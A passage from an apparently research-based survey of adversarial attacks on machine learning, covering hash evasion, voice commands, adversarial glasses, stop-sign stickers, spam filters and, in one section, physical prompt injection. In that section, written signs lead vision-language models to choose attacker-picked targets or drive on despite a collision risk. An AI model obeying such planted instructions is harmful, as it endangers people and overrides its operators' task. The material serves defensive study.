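| Average hashing | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

Raising the threshold catches more altered pictures, but it also flags more innocent ones. With 500,000 pictures in the library and the highest threshold, pHash missed only 3.4% of altered pictures, but most innocent pictures were also within that threshold of something in the library.

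Adding altered copies to the library doesn't help much either. Jain and colleagues altered each of 100 pictures 50 times and found that the distance between the hashes of different versions was about equal to the threshold for a match, so adding one version to the library would often fail to block another.

Unlimited access to hashes is a reasonable assumption for software on the user's phone, but a website can keep its matching system on its own servers. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) notes that researchers have also evaded server-side matching with a limited number of queries, and that a change that evades one hash is likely to evade many others.

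### Stronger hashes and the duty to remove

Many newer hashes use neural networks. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in *Double Down on Defense* and found that an attacker with full knowledge evaded them 98.6% of the time on average. In their defence, DualShield, the platform compares many slightly noisy versions of each uploaded picture with noisy versions of the library picture and takes the majority result. The platform also slightly changes each protected picture before its owner publishes it, which makes later copies harder to push out of range.

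Together, the two parts cut the average evasion rate to 11.8%. One of the eight hashes matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, so its evasion rate of zero means little. Without it, the average is 13.5%, still a large improvement.

These figures apply to an attacker who must stay within an $\ell_2$ limit, but pirates can crop the picture. With DualShield, one hash missed 23.6% of images altered in ordinary ways, up from 0.5%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. DualShield's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover such changes.

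The second part of the defence also works only if the attacker never had the unprotected original. A film studio might be able to ensure this before a release, but it is too late for someone whose intimate pictures another person already has. With only the first part, the average evasion rate was 43.8%.

US law gives that person another option. Under the Take It Down Act, platforms have 48 hours from a request to remove an intimate image shared without consent, along with any copies, according to Federal Trade Commission advice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The duty covers deepfakes, which are fake pictures made or altered by computer. The first removal doesn't depend on a classifier, because the victim has already identified the picture. Platforms must find the copies by matching, so an abuser who alters the picture before reposting it may escape the search, and the victim may have to find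 and report the new version. A 48-hour deadline wouldn't help a boxing promoter stop pirated streams, because the event is over in an evening.

### A defence that scored zero

To block intimate pictures that nobody has reported yet, a platform needs a classifier rather than a library of known pictures. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the best defence available in 2018 would help such a classifier. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as a stand-in, so the attacker's picture had to clearly show the original digit instead of a particular person.

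Madry and colleagues designed the defence to withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues treated every pixel brighter than 0.7, and every pixel within two steps of one, as part of the digit. They changed only the background, by any amount. The model's accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read the digits.

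Their other attack drew a line at a random angle across each digit. It needed a median of only six queries and used no information about the model or its training data. If each line has the same independent chance of success, a median of six means that roughly one line in nine works.

The defender cannot fix this just by training the model with a larger $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. All ten digits then become the same blank picture, and no classifier can do better than guess. Turning a black background white requires an $\epsilon$ of 1, which allows any picture.

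The $\ell_2$ norm has the same problem. If an attacker turns 400 background pixels from black to white, the size of the change is $\sqrt{400} = 20$. Erasing a digit made of 100 white pixels and writing another of the same size changes at most 200 pixels, so the size of that change is at most $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$. Any limit that allows the new background therefore also lets the attacker replace a 3 with a 7, and the classifier should then change its answer. Gilmer and colleagues report that their background changes were this large in every $\ell_p$ norm.

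### Testing on changes left out of training

Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several families of content-preserving changes, training a model on some and testing it on the others. This imitates the position of a platform that doesn't know what uploaders will try next. They consider such a test more reliable than searching for the worst change within a limit, because many published searches had missed attacks that worked. They don't expect the test to be enough against an intelligent attacker.

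Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test along these lines for photographs in 100 categories. They left out six kinds of attack: warping, changes to the picture's compressed form, artificial fog, artificial snow, striped textures, and changes limited by the $\ell_1$ norm. In each case the attacker searches for the most damaging version, such as the worst arrangement of fog. A model $M$ gets a score for each attack $A$, based on its accuracy at six strengths $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$:

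$$\text{score}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}.$$

ATA is the best accuracy among models trained against that same attack. A score of 100 therefore means the model does as well as if its developers had known about the attack in advance.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | $\ell_\infty$ score | Average score on the six left-out attacks |
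|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\epsilon = 4$ brightness steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\epsilon = 32$ brightness steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$ attacks, best result | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, best result | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Norm-bounded training carries over to other attacks to some extent, more than the digit experiment might suggest. But raising $\epsilon$ from 4 to 32 improved the $\ell_\infty$ score while making the model worse against attacks it hadn't trained on, so choosing by the $\ell_\infty$ score alone would have selected the wrong model. Training against two norms at once took twice as much computation as training against $\ell_2$ alone and gained almost nothing.

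Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, which mixes random, harmless alterations into the training pictures. It raised one network's average score on the left-out attacks from 13.2 to 23.2. Training on attacks produced far higher scores, but AugMix didn't lower the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of test to 23 types of change on six datasets. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that training a text-message filter on some alterations protected it almost fully against similar ones, but not against changes to the underlying character codes. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to update a model as new attacks appear, which may suit a platform that can collect examples of uploaders' attacks.

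The result of such a test depends on which changes the researchers think of. Fog and snow are useful for finding weaknesses, but few pirates would add them to a stream of a boxing match. Most researchers probably wouldn't think to test a film hidden inside a 360-degree video.

### Measuring content with a neural network

Researchers could also replace the norm with a distance closer to human judgment. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* limits the attacker's changes using LPIPS, a neural network score for how different two images look, and trains a model on attacks within that limit. It reports that the defence carries over to types of attack not used in training.

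This limit is meant to approximate the changes that people can't see, so it doesn't fit attackers who only need the content to survive. A tightly cropped boxing match looks very different side by side with the full picture, but it still shows the fight. A limit loose enough to allow the crop might also allow pictures with different content, as limits based on norms do.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that some of the best measures of whether two pictures have similar content are themselves deep neural networks, the same kind of system that researchers want to use them to test. Suppose a tester searches for a picture that a classifier gets wrong but that LPIPS, one such measure, rates as close to the original. The search may instead find a picture whose content has changed but that LPIPS wrongly rates as close. The classifier would then be right to give a different answer, but the tester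 would record a failure.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that LPIPS is vulnerable to adversarial changes, and so is DreamSim, a newer measure fitted to human judgments. Researchers have built more robust versions, including R-LPIPS, made by training LPIPS on attacked pictures. Classifier defences use the same technique, and in Kang and colleagues' tests it worked much better against the attacks used in training than against others. A tester who relies on such a measure would still need to ask people what they see in a sample of the pictures.

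## Attacks in front of people: voices, faces and road signs

Voice assistants, entrance cameras and self-driving cars take input from places where people may be present. An attacker has to produce a real sound, face or object, and somebody nearby may notice it and step in. The input constraint depends on what that person can perceive and whether they have a reason to act.

### Hidden commands and talking devices

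An attacker who wants a home assistant to unlock a door while someone is in the room could play a noise that the device recognises as speech but people don't. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, distorted spoken commands in this way without any inside knowledge of the speech recogniser. They played the distorted commands to two phones from about three metres away and paid online workers to transcribe them.

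| Command | Phones, normal version | People, normal version | Phones, distorted version | People, distorted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 89% | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 69% | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 87% | 40% | 94% |

The disguise failed completely for "Call 911", perhaps because the phrase is familiar. Carlini and colleagues did much better against a different speech recogniser, of which they had full knowledge. The recogniser identified one command in 82 of 100 plays, while people got the meaning right in only 1 of 377 transcriptions. That command took 32 hours to compute, and the loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room.

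The attacker can instead make a small change to an ordinary recording. Discover's *You hear one thing, but the computer hears another* describes an experiment in which researchers used 100 recorded clips and made an open-source transcription program produce text of their choosing every time. They could also hide text in classical music. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the altered audio was 99% similar to the original. But Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) report in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* that the attack worked only when the program received the file directly. They also tested six kinds of attack on commercial systems, including Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby, and found the systems more resistant than earlier research had suggested.

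The sound used in an attack has to be non-suspicious, which is a different requirement from being unintelligible or close to an original. A burst of static would be odd in a quiet bedroom, but nobody would notice it beside a busy road, so a clean-sounding recording isn't always the better disguise. The attacker also doesn't need to start from somebody else's recording, and could write a voicemail or an advertisement for the purpose.

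Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, used ultrasound to control an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from two to three metres away. People in the room cannot hear the commands, so the attacker faces only physical limits.

If the device confirms each command aloud, disguising the command no longer hides the attack from people in the room. The attacker can either wait until the house is empty or accept being noticed, and in both cases can use any sound that works. The spoken reply thus turns a non-suspicious attack into an unconstrained one. An attacker who hides commands in music may not be able to wait, because the timing depends on when somebody plays it.

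A device's reply to a command offers no protection when nobody is home to notice it. The device could ask the user to confirm, but Carlini and colleagues point out that the attacker can hide the expected "yes" in the same recording. A random question is harder to answer in advance. The researchers tested two existing systems of audio puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. Google's speech recognition transcribed more than half of one system's puzzles perfectly, and more than two-thirds of the other's. A code typed on a keypad would avoid the problem, since no sound can enter it.

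### Banned visitors and impostors

In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, face recognition is used at an entrance to keep out banned visitors. The guards check that everyone's face is visible but don't know the banned faces. A banned visitor can therefore look like anyone, as long as the camera finds no match and the face seems real.

An impostor has a harder task, because they have to match someone on the system's list of approved people. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried both tasks with patterned spectacle frames, which cost about 22 cents each to print. Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of a camera. The team had full knowledge of the two recognition models it attacked, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143.

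When the wearer only had to avoid being correctly identified, the frames worked on 80% to 100% of images. Results for impersonation varied much more. The last column counts only matches above a confidence threshold, which an operator would set to keep out strangers.

| Person the wearer had to match | Model | Images matched to that person | Matched above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milla Jovovich | 10 people | 87.9% | 48.5% |
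| A fellow researcher | 10 people | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| Clive Owen | 10 people | 16.1% | 0% |
| John Malkovich | 143 people | 100% | 100% |
| Colin Powell | 143 people | 16.2% | 0% |
| Carson Daly | 143 people | 100% | 100% |

Sharif and colleagues took the pictures indoors, at a fixed distance and with steady lighting. They wanted the frames to be inconspicuous but didn't test whether onlookers noticed them, which they acknowledge would require a study with human subjects. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) reports a later design that is less conspicuous and works more reliably.

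The man whom the system identified as Milla Jovovich was 41 and looked nothing like her. If the system had shown a guard her photograph after the match, the guard would have stopped him. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an impostor with a choice would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which could fool the guard as well as the camera. Cruder 3D-printed masks had already fooled face recognition, but Sharif and colleagues note that they are conspicuous and that checks for a live face stop most of them.

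If the guard compares faces, the impostor has to look like the approved person. Making the camera system resistant to small changes doesn't help here, because such a disguise would also fool an attentive human. If the guard doesn't compare faces, the impostor only has to look like an ordinary visitor, and the printed frames become more useful.

The frames also suit someone who wants to avoid face recognition in shops and later deny having tried. Sharif and colleagues suggest that such a person could blame the system for failing to recognize them. A mask would hide the face more reliably, but it would make the intent hard to deny.

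Some attacks can get past a guard because people can't see the changes. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small device that shines infrared light on the wearer's face, and reports finding a workable pattern in over 70% of cases. People nearby see an uncovered face, but the light must show up in the camera's picture, so a guard watching the video feed might notice it.

### Stickers on stop signs

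Road signs are perhaps the most cited example in research on small perturbations. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They built two sign classifiers, one trained on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added, and used full knowledge of both to design changes to a stop sign. The changes had to stay on the sign's surface, use printable colours and work from many distances and angles. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

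| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign, with subtle changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that form graffiti words | American | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The car travelled at up to 20 miles per hour, and the researchers cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With rougher cropping, the black and white stickers made the American classifier give the intended label in 70% of images and any wrong label in 90%. For the German classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

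A real car must also find the sign in a wider view. It does this with a detector, a program that locates objects in a picture. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a test in which these sign stickers did not fool standard detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues say an improved version of their method can fool them. *Adversarial camera stickers* instead puts a sticker on the camera lens, which leaves the sign untouched but requires the attacker to get to the car.

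The stickers were visible, but Eykholt and colleagues shaped them like graffiti because people are used to seeing graffiti on signs and ignore it. A sign with these stickers is a non-suspicious input. Gilmer and colleagues note that it fits the standard rules only if the norm counts changed pixels and the limit is fairly high.

They also ask why anyone who wanted to cause a crash would bother making small changes to a sign. The attacker could knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, and a sign lying on the ground goes undetected in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so makers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing and misleading signs even if nobody attacks. A classifier that resists small changes but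 misreads ordinary signs more often might make the car less safe.

However, human drivers also notice a fallen sign, and somebody will probably report it. Stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for months, affect only automated cars and leave investigators unsure whether anyone meant harm. They have these advantages even though people can see them, because the attacker only needs passers-by not to report the sign.

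### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system, using altered speed limit signs. It didn't show how many other cars would make the same mistakes.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from 2023 and 2024. The cars came from a list of five models, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, and the researchers did not disclose which one they left out. They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from the car, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Because the cars' software was secret, they designed the stickers for each attack using two publicly available machine learning models. They then drove towards the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car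 park.

Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs; one did both. This gave five functions to attack and 30 combinations of function, attack and model. Wang and colleagues tried each combination three times. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, a success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks had fooled unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average.

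Published success rates poorly predicted which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues had a rate of only 18.9%, but it hid the stop sign from one car in all three tries. But three tries are very few, since an attack that works 40% of the time would succeed all three times about 6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason why signs are hard to hide. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, but to make it register a false sign, one success is enough. If an attack works with probability $p$ in each of $k$ independent stretches of road, the chances are

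$$P(\text{hide}) = p^k, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $k = 5$, hiding the sign works about 3% of the time and faking one about 97%. A paper that averages over the stretches would report 50% in both cases. Wang and colleagues reanalysed earlier attacks with a measure that accounts for this memory, and some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

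Memory of signs can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the only car the researchers fooled had it.

These results also help compare stickers with a fallen sign. Suppose a fallen sign affects every automated car that relies on it, but road crews put it back after one day. Stickers that fool a share $s$ of those cars for $t$ days affect more of them only if $s \times t > 1$. If $s$ is one in fifteen, roughly the overall rate in the tests, the stickers have to stay up for more than 15 days. An attacker who knows that a particular car model is vulnerable could do much better, though knocking the sign over is still the better option for causing a single crash the same day.

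### Signs that a model reads as instructions

Some experimental robots and vehicles decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and replies in text. An attacker can try to influence the model with a written sign, a physical form of prompt injection. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can put a sign where the camera will see it but can't touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker knows the task and the developer's standing instructions and can test signs on the model beforehand, but doesn't know the model's internals.

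They tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, two models from 2024. The figures show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. It sometimes gave that answer even without a sign. The researchers designed the signs without using the pictures in the first three rows. The last two rows come from a small real vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
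|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car chooses its next move | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The sign's wording mattered more than its look, though both helped. In the landing task, GPT-4o picked the attacker's roof 6.3% of the time when the sign had well-chosen colours but poor wording, and 25.5% of the time when it had good wording in plain black and white. With both good wording and good colours, the rate was 72.8% on the pictures used to design the sign.

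In this attack the model reads the sign correctly but gives it too much weight, whereas stickers on a stop sign make the classifier misread it. In the robot car test, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision in its explanation but still recommended driving on because the sign suggested that this was safe. Resistance to small pixel changes would not prevent this, and models that read text better may be more vulnerable. Burbano and colleagues think the signs carried over to new pictures better on GPT-4o than on InternVL2.5 because GPT-4o recognizes text better.

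Newer studies report similar weaknesses. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested ten models in simulated environments and reports success rates of 70% to 98%, without access to the model or to the user's request. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed 20 different written notes in front of a robot that sorts objects. Some notes looked like ordinary signs, some redefined the task, some claimed authority and some contradicted the user's command. The robot's model almost never went wrong unless its reasoning mentioned the note, but it often mentioned a note without following it. The risk is therefore roughly a product:

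$$P(\text{compromise}) \approx P(\text{notices the note}) \times P(\text{follows it} \mid \text{notices it}).$$

Models differed a lot on both factors. A developer can reduce the first by masking text in the picture. They can reduce the second by telling the model to distrust notes or by adding a separate check of its plan. Samarakoon and colleagues evaluated all three.

People nearby barely constrain this attacker. People in the street can't read a sign on a roof. English speakers might notice a strange instruction on a sign at ground level, so Burbano and colleagues also tried Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, and all three worked in their examples. The attacker could also use a removable display and clear the message afterwards. Even a bystander who understands the sign may not know that a machine will act on it. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) studies the same kind of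 attack on wearable cameras, where the wearer can also see a misleading poster but may take it for an odd advertisement.

The vehicle has to read road signs and respond to unfamiliar construction workers, so a developer can't simply make it ignore written text or accept instructions only from approved people. Burbano and colleagues conclude that it must assess whether an instruction is appropriate in context. A simpler safeguard may be enough to prevent the most dangerous mistakes. In the robot car test, an automatic brake triggered by a distance sensor could have prevented the collision regardless of what was written on the sign.

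### Licence plates

A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines might alter a licence plate so that a camera's software misreads it. The driver has a reason to keep the change subtle, because a police officer who stops the car for something else will look at the plate.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the attack fails anyway, because people can review the photographs. If the software reads the plate as somebody else's, that person may get the fine and challenge it in court. Someone then reads the correct number in the photograph. This is easier the closer the altered plate looks to the original, so an invisible change leaves the driver easy to identify.

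The driver needs a plate that looks normal at the roadside but is unreadable in the photograph. A retractable cover does this, and so might a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate. Fake mud hides the number at the roadside too, but it looks innocent. These methods would defeat a human reviewer as well as the software, so the driver has little reason to attack the software.

### Constraints and defences in each case

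The defences in the last column follow from who can intervene and what the attacker wants. They don't require the classifier to resist adversarial examples.

| Case | Binding constraint | Defence outside the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant that acts silently while someone listens | The sound must not seem suspicious | Spoken reply, with time to cancel |
| Voice assistant in an empty house | None | Typed code for doors and purchases |
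| Banned visitor with guards present | The face must look real and ordinary | Identity documents checked at the entrance |
| Impostor whose face a guard compares | The face must resemble one approved person | Entry card or code as well as a face |
| Stop sign, single crash | None | Car that can handle a missing sign |
| Stop sign, lasting attack | Passers-by must not report the sign | The same, plus regular sign inspections |
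| Written sign aimed at a robot or vehicle | The model must be able to read it; people rarely matter | Separate brake or safety check that can overrule the model |
| Licence plate | Normal at the roadside, unreadable in the photograph | Human review, and roadside checks for covers and sprays |

Some of these defences make the system less convenient. Someone who wants to open a door by voice because both hands are full can't easily type a code. A warning beep after each command is less of a nuisance, but Carlini and colleagues expect that most users would soon stop paying attention to it. It therefore makes sense to save the stricter checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as unlocking a door, and let anyone in the room change the music.

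## Spam and other text that must deliver a message

Gilmer and colleagues class spam as content-constrained input, because a spammer earns nothing unless somebody reads the message, understands the offer and responds. An attacker without this constraint could get past most filters by sending a weather forecast. Spammers are less constrained in other ways, since they write the whole message themselves, need no starting input, and don't mind if it is obviously spam. An attacker who plays a sound or puts up a sign, by contrast, may have to worry about bystanders.

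A mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, describes a trick that is limited by this constraint. The spammer replies to something the recipient wrote on a public mailing list, keeping the original subject line and text and adding an advertisement. The recipient's own words will get the reply past a filter trained on that person's mail, and people look at replies to their messages. But the post's author thinks the result is a poor sales pitch, and it costs far more than sending one message to millions of addresses. The author had seen the trick in real spam, but very rarely.

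If a spammer sends $N$ messages and earns $v$ from each response, the income is roughly

$$N \times P(\text{delivered}) \times P(\text{response} \mid \text{delivered}) \times v.$$

If a disguise raises the share of spam messages delivered from 1% to 10% but makes readers twenty times less likely to respond, the spammer earns half as much as before. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) includes this tradeoff in a model of spam filtering as a game. Each change to a message costs the spammer something, so the spammer makes the changes only if their total cost is less than the gain from delivery.

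### Any message or one particular message

Spammers also differ in how much of the message they can change. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spectrum from a spammer who wants to disguise one particular message to one who will settle for any message. A seller of counterfeit watches can change the wording, the price and even the product, but someone spreading a false rumour about one company's shares has to keep the company's name and the rumour.

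An attacker limited to a fixed set of words can still change a message's meaning by reordering them. Barreno and colleagues rearrange the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The second version sounds like a warning, but a filter that only checks which words are present treats the two as identical. In their example, the spammer sends the harmless version first so that the filter learns to accept the advertisement that follows.

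A spammer with many versions of an advertisement needs only one to get past the filter. If each version independently had a 5% chance of getting through, 14 versions would give the spammer about an even chance of success, as in the test set attack. But versions of one advertisement have a lot in common, so a filter that blocks the first will probably block most of the others, and the spammer may need many more than 14.

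### How a filter weighs words

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. The filter learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent pieces of evidence. For a message with words $w_1, \dots, w_k$, it adds up a score:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}.$$

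The filter blocks a message if its score is above a threshold. Words that are more common in spam have positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative ones.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and the filter blocks a message only if it is at least 90% likely to be spam. That means odds of at least 9 to 1, so the threshold is ln 9, or about 2.20. The frequencies below are invented.

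| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Weight | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 4% | 0.1% | +3.69 | 3.69 |
| discount | 5% | 0.5% | +2.30 | 5.99 |
| buy | 10% | 5% | +0.69 | 6.68 |
| meeting (added) | 0.5% | 5% | −2.30 | 4.38 |
| attached (added) | 1% | 10% | −2.30 | 2.08 |

The first three words give odds of 800 to 1 that the message is spam, so the filter blocks it. Adding two harmless words lowers the odds to 8 to 1, and the message gets through. The filter still estimates an 89% probability of spam, but the designer set a high threshold to avoid losing real mail. The reader sees the same offer of discount pills, with two out-of-place words at the end.

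Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. They were trying both, with little success against his own filter, which still caught over 99.7% of spam.

### Good words

People disagreed about whether added words worked in practice, and their views tended to match the products they sold. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, points out that two companies with other kinds of filter said adding words worked, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect. Graham, whose filter was also Bayesian, had argued that the most useful words are the names of a person's friends and the terms that person uses at work. These differ between recipients, and a spammer has no way to know them.

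Graham-Cumming had tested this on his own filter in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, the filter let through only 0.04% of the altered copies. He then put a remote image in each message to show the spammer whether the message had arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that got spam through. They apparently included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and the mailing-list post suggests that he might have attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. These words would be of little use against anybody else, and the spammer gets no feedback if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

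A filter shared by many users is a better target. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter served all users, because few had labelled enough messages for a personal one. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used logistic regression, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

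| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Test messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Made things worse | Made things worse | None |
| Common in English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | None |
| Common in English, rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

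The ranges come from different collections of English text, such as news articles and online discussions. Random words made a message look more like spam because spammers had already used them so often.

Before any attack, logistic regression missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, but a spammer who could test words against the filter could beat it much more easily. Adding the word it most associated with legitimate mail moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the logistic regression filter to keep its weights smaller, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but still fewer than for naive Bayes. A filter's error rate on ordinary spam is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist a spammer who can test words.

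Nearly 70,000 test messages is a lot, but a large enough campaign can justify that many. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 tests reasonable for a spammer who then gets 10 million messages through. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many.

### Retraining

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, word lists found by testing cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% to 87%, and the amount that logistic regression blocked by more than 99%. They then retrained each filter on 5,000 recent messages in which the spam contained good words. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack, because a good word no longer indicates legitimate mail once spammers overuse it.

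The experiment doesn't cover what happens when the spammer looks for new words. Lowd and Meek assume, "and hope", that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can search. Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of this contest and found that it never settled. Spammers used certain words until the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email, then dropped them. After the words disappeared from spam, the filter began treating them as signs of legitimate email again, and the spammers went back to them.

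Retraining also gives spammers a new way to attack, because they can send messages meant to mistrain the filter. Graham-Cumming tried to dilute what a filter had learned about spam by sending messages that each contained one made-up word. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 real spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each. He also cites a 2004 experiment in which common English words in the training spam made a filter block more legitimate mail. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. This does little to help spammers directly, but users may turn off a filter that blocks their legitimate mail.

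### When counting changed words makes sense

Gilmer and colleagues criticise most norm limits, but they accept the one that Dalvi and colleagues use for spam. It is an $\ell_0$ limit, which restricts how many features of the input can change. Each feature records whether a particular word is in the message. The spammer doesn't want to alter their sales text, so they can only add words. Each added word reduces the spammer's payoff by one unit and a delivered message increases it by 20, so the spammer has no reason to add more than 20 words.

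This differs from the standard rules in that the spammer writes the starting message. The limit measures how far the spammer has moved from the text they would most like to send. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, use a more general version, in which $x^a$ is the spammer's preferred message and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit:

$$\text{cost}(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|.$$

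If every feature is yes or no and every $a_i$ is 1, the cost is just the number of changed words.

Dalvi and colleagues tested their model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The results below are for a filter whose designer considers blocking a legitimate message ten times as bad as letting a spam message through.

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Spam missed by a filter that expects the attack |
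|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The second filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have changed into the message it received, and counts their probabilities as evidence that the message is spam. This undid almost all the damage from added words. It worked less well against synonyms, which also let the spammer remove words that suggest spam.

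These results depend on strong assumptions. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the original filter and always chose the disguise that took the least effort, but didn't know that the filter had changed. Lowd and Meek call this unrealistic. All the legitimate mail was about linguistics, so a few technical terms were probably enough to make an advertisement look legitimate. The figure of 20 units was also assumed rather than measured.

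A limit on the number of changed words also stops making sense if the recipient never sees the added words. A spammer can hide a thousand words in the code behind a message, and each one takes almost no effort to add. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, describes a related trick in which spammers used a table to assemble readable text from fragments. A filter that reads the code detects many changed features, while the recipient sees an ordinary advertisement. The number of changed words is a fair measure of the spammer's effort only if the filter reads the same text as the recipient.

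### Misspellings

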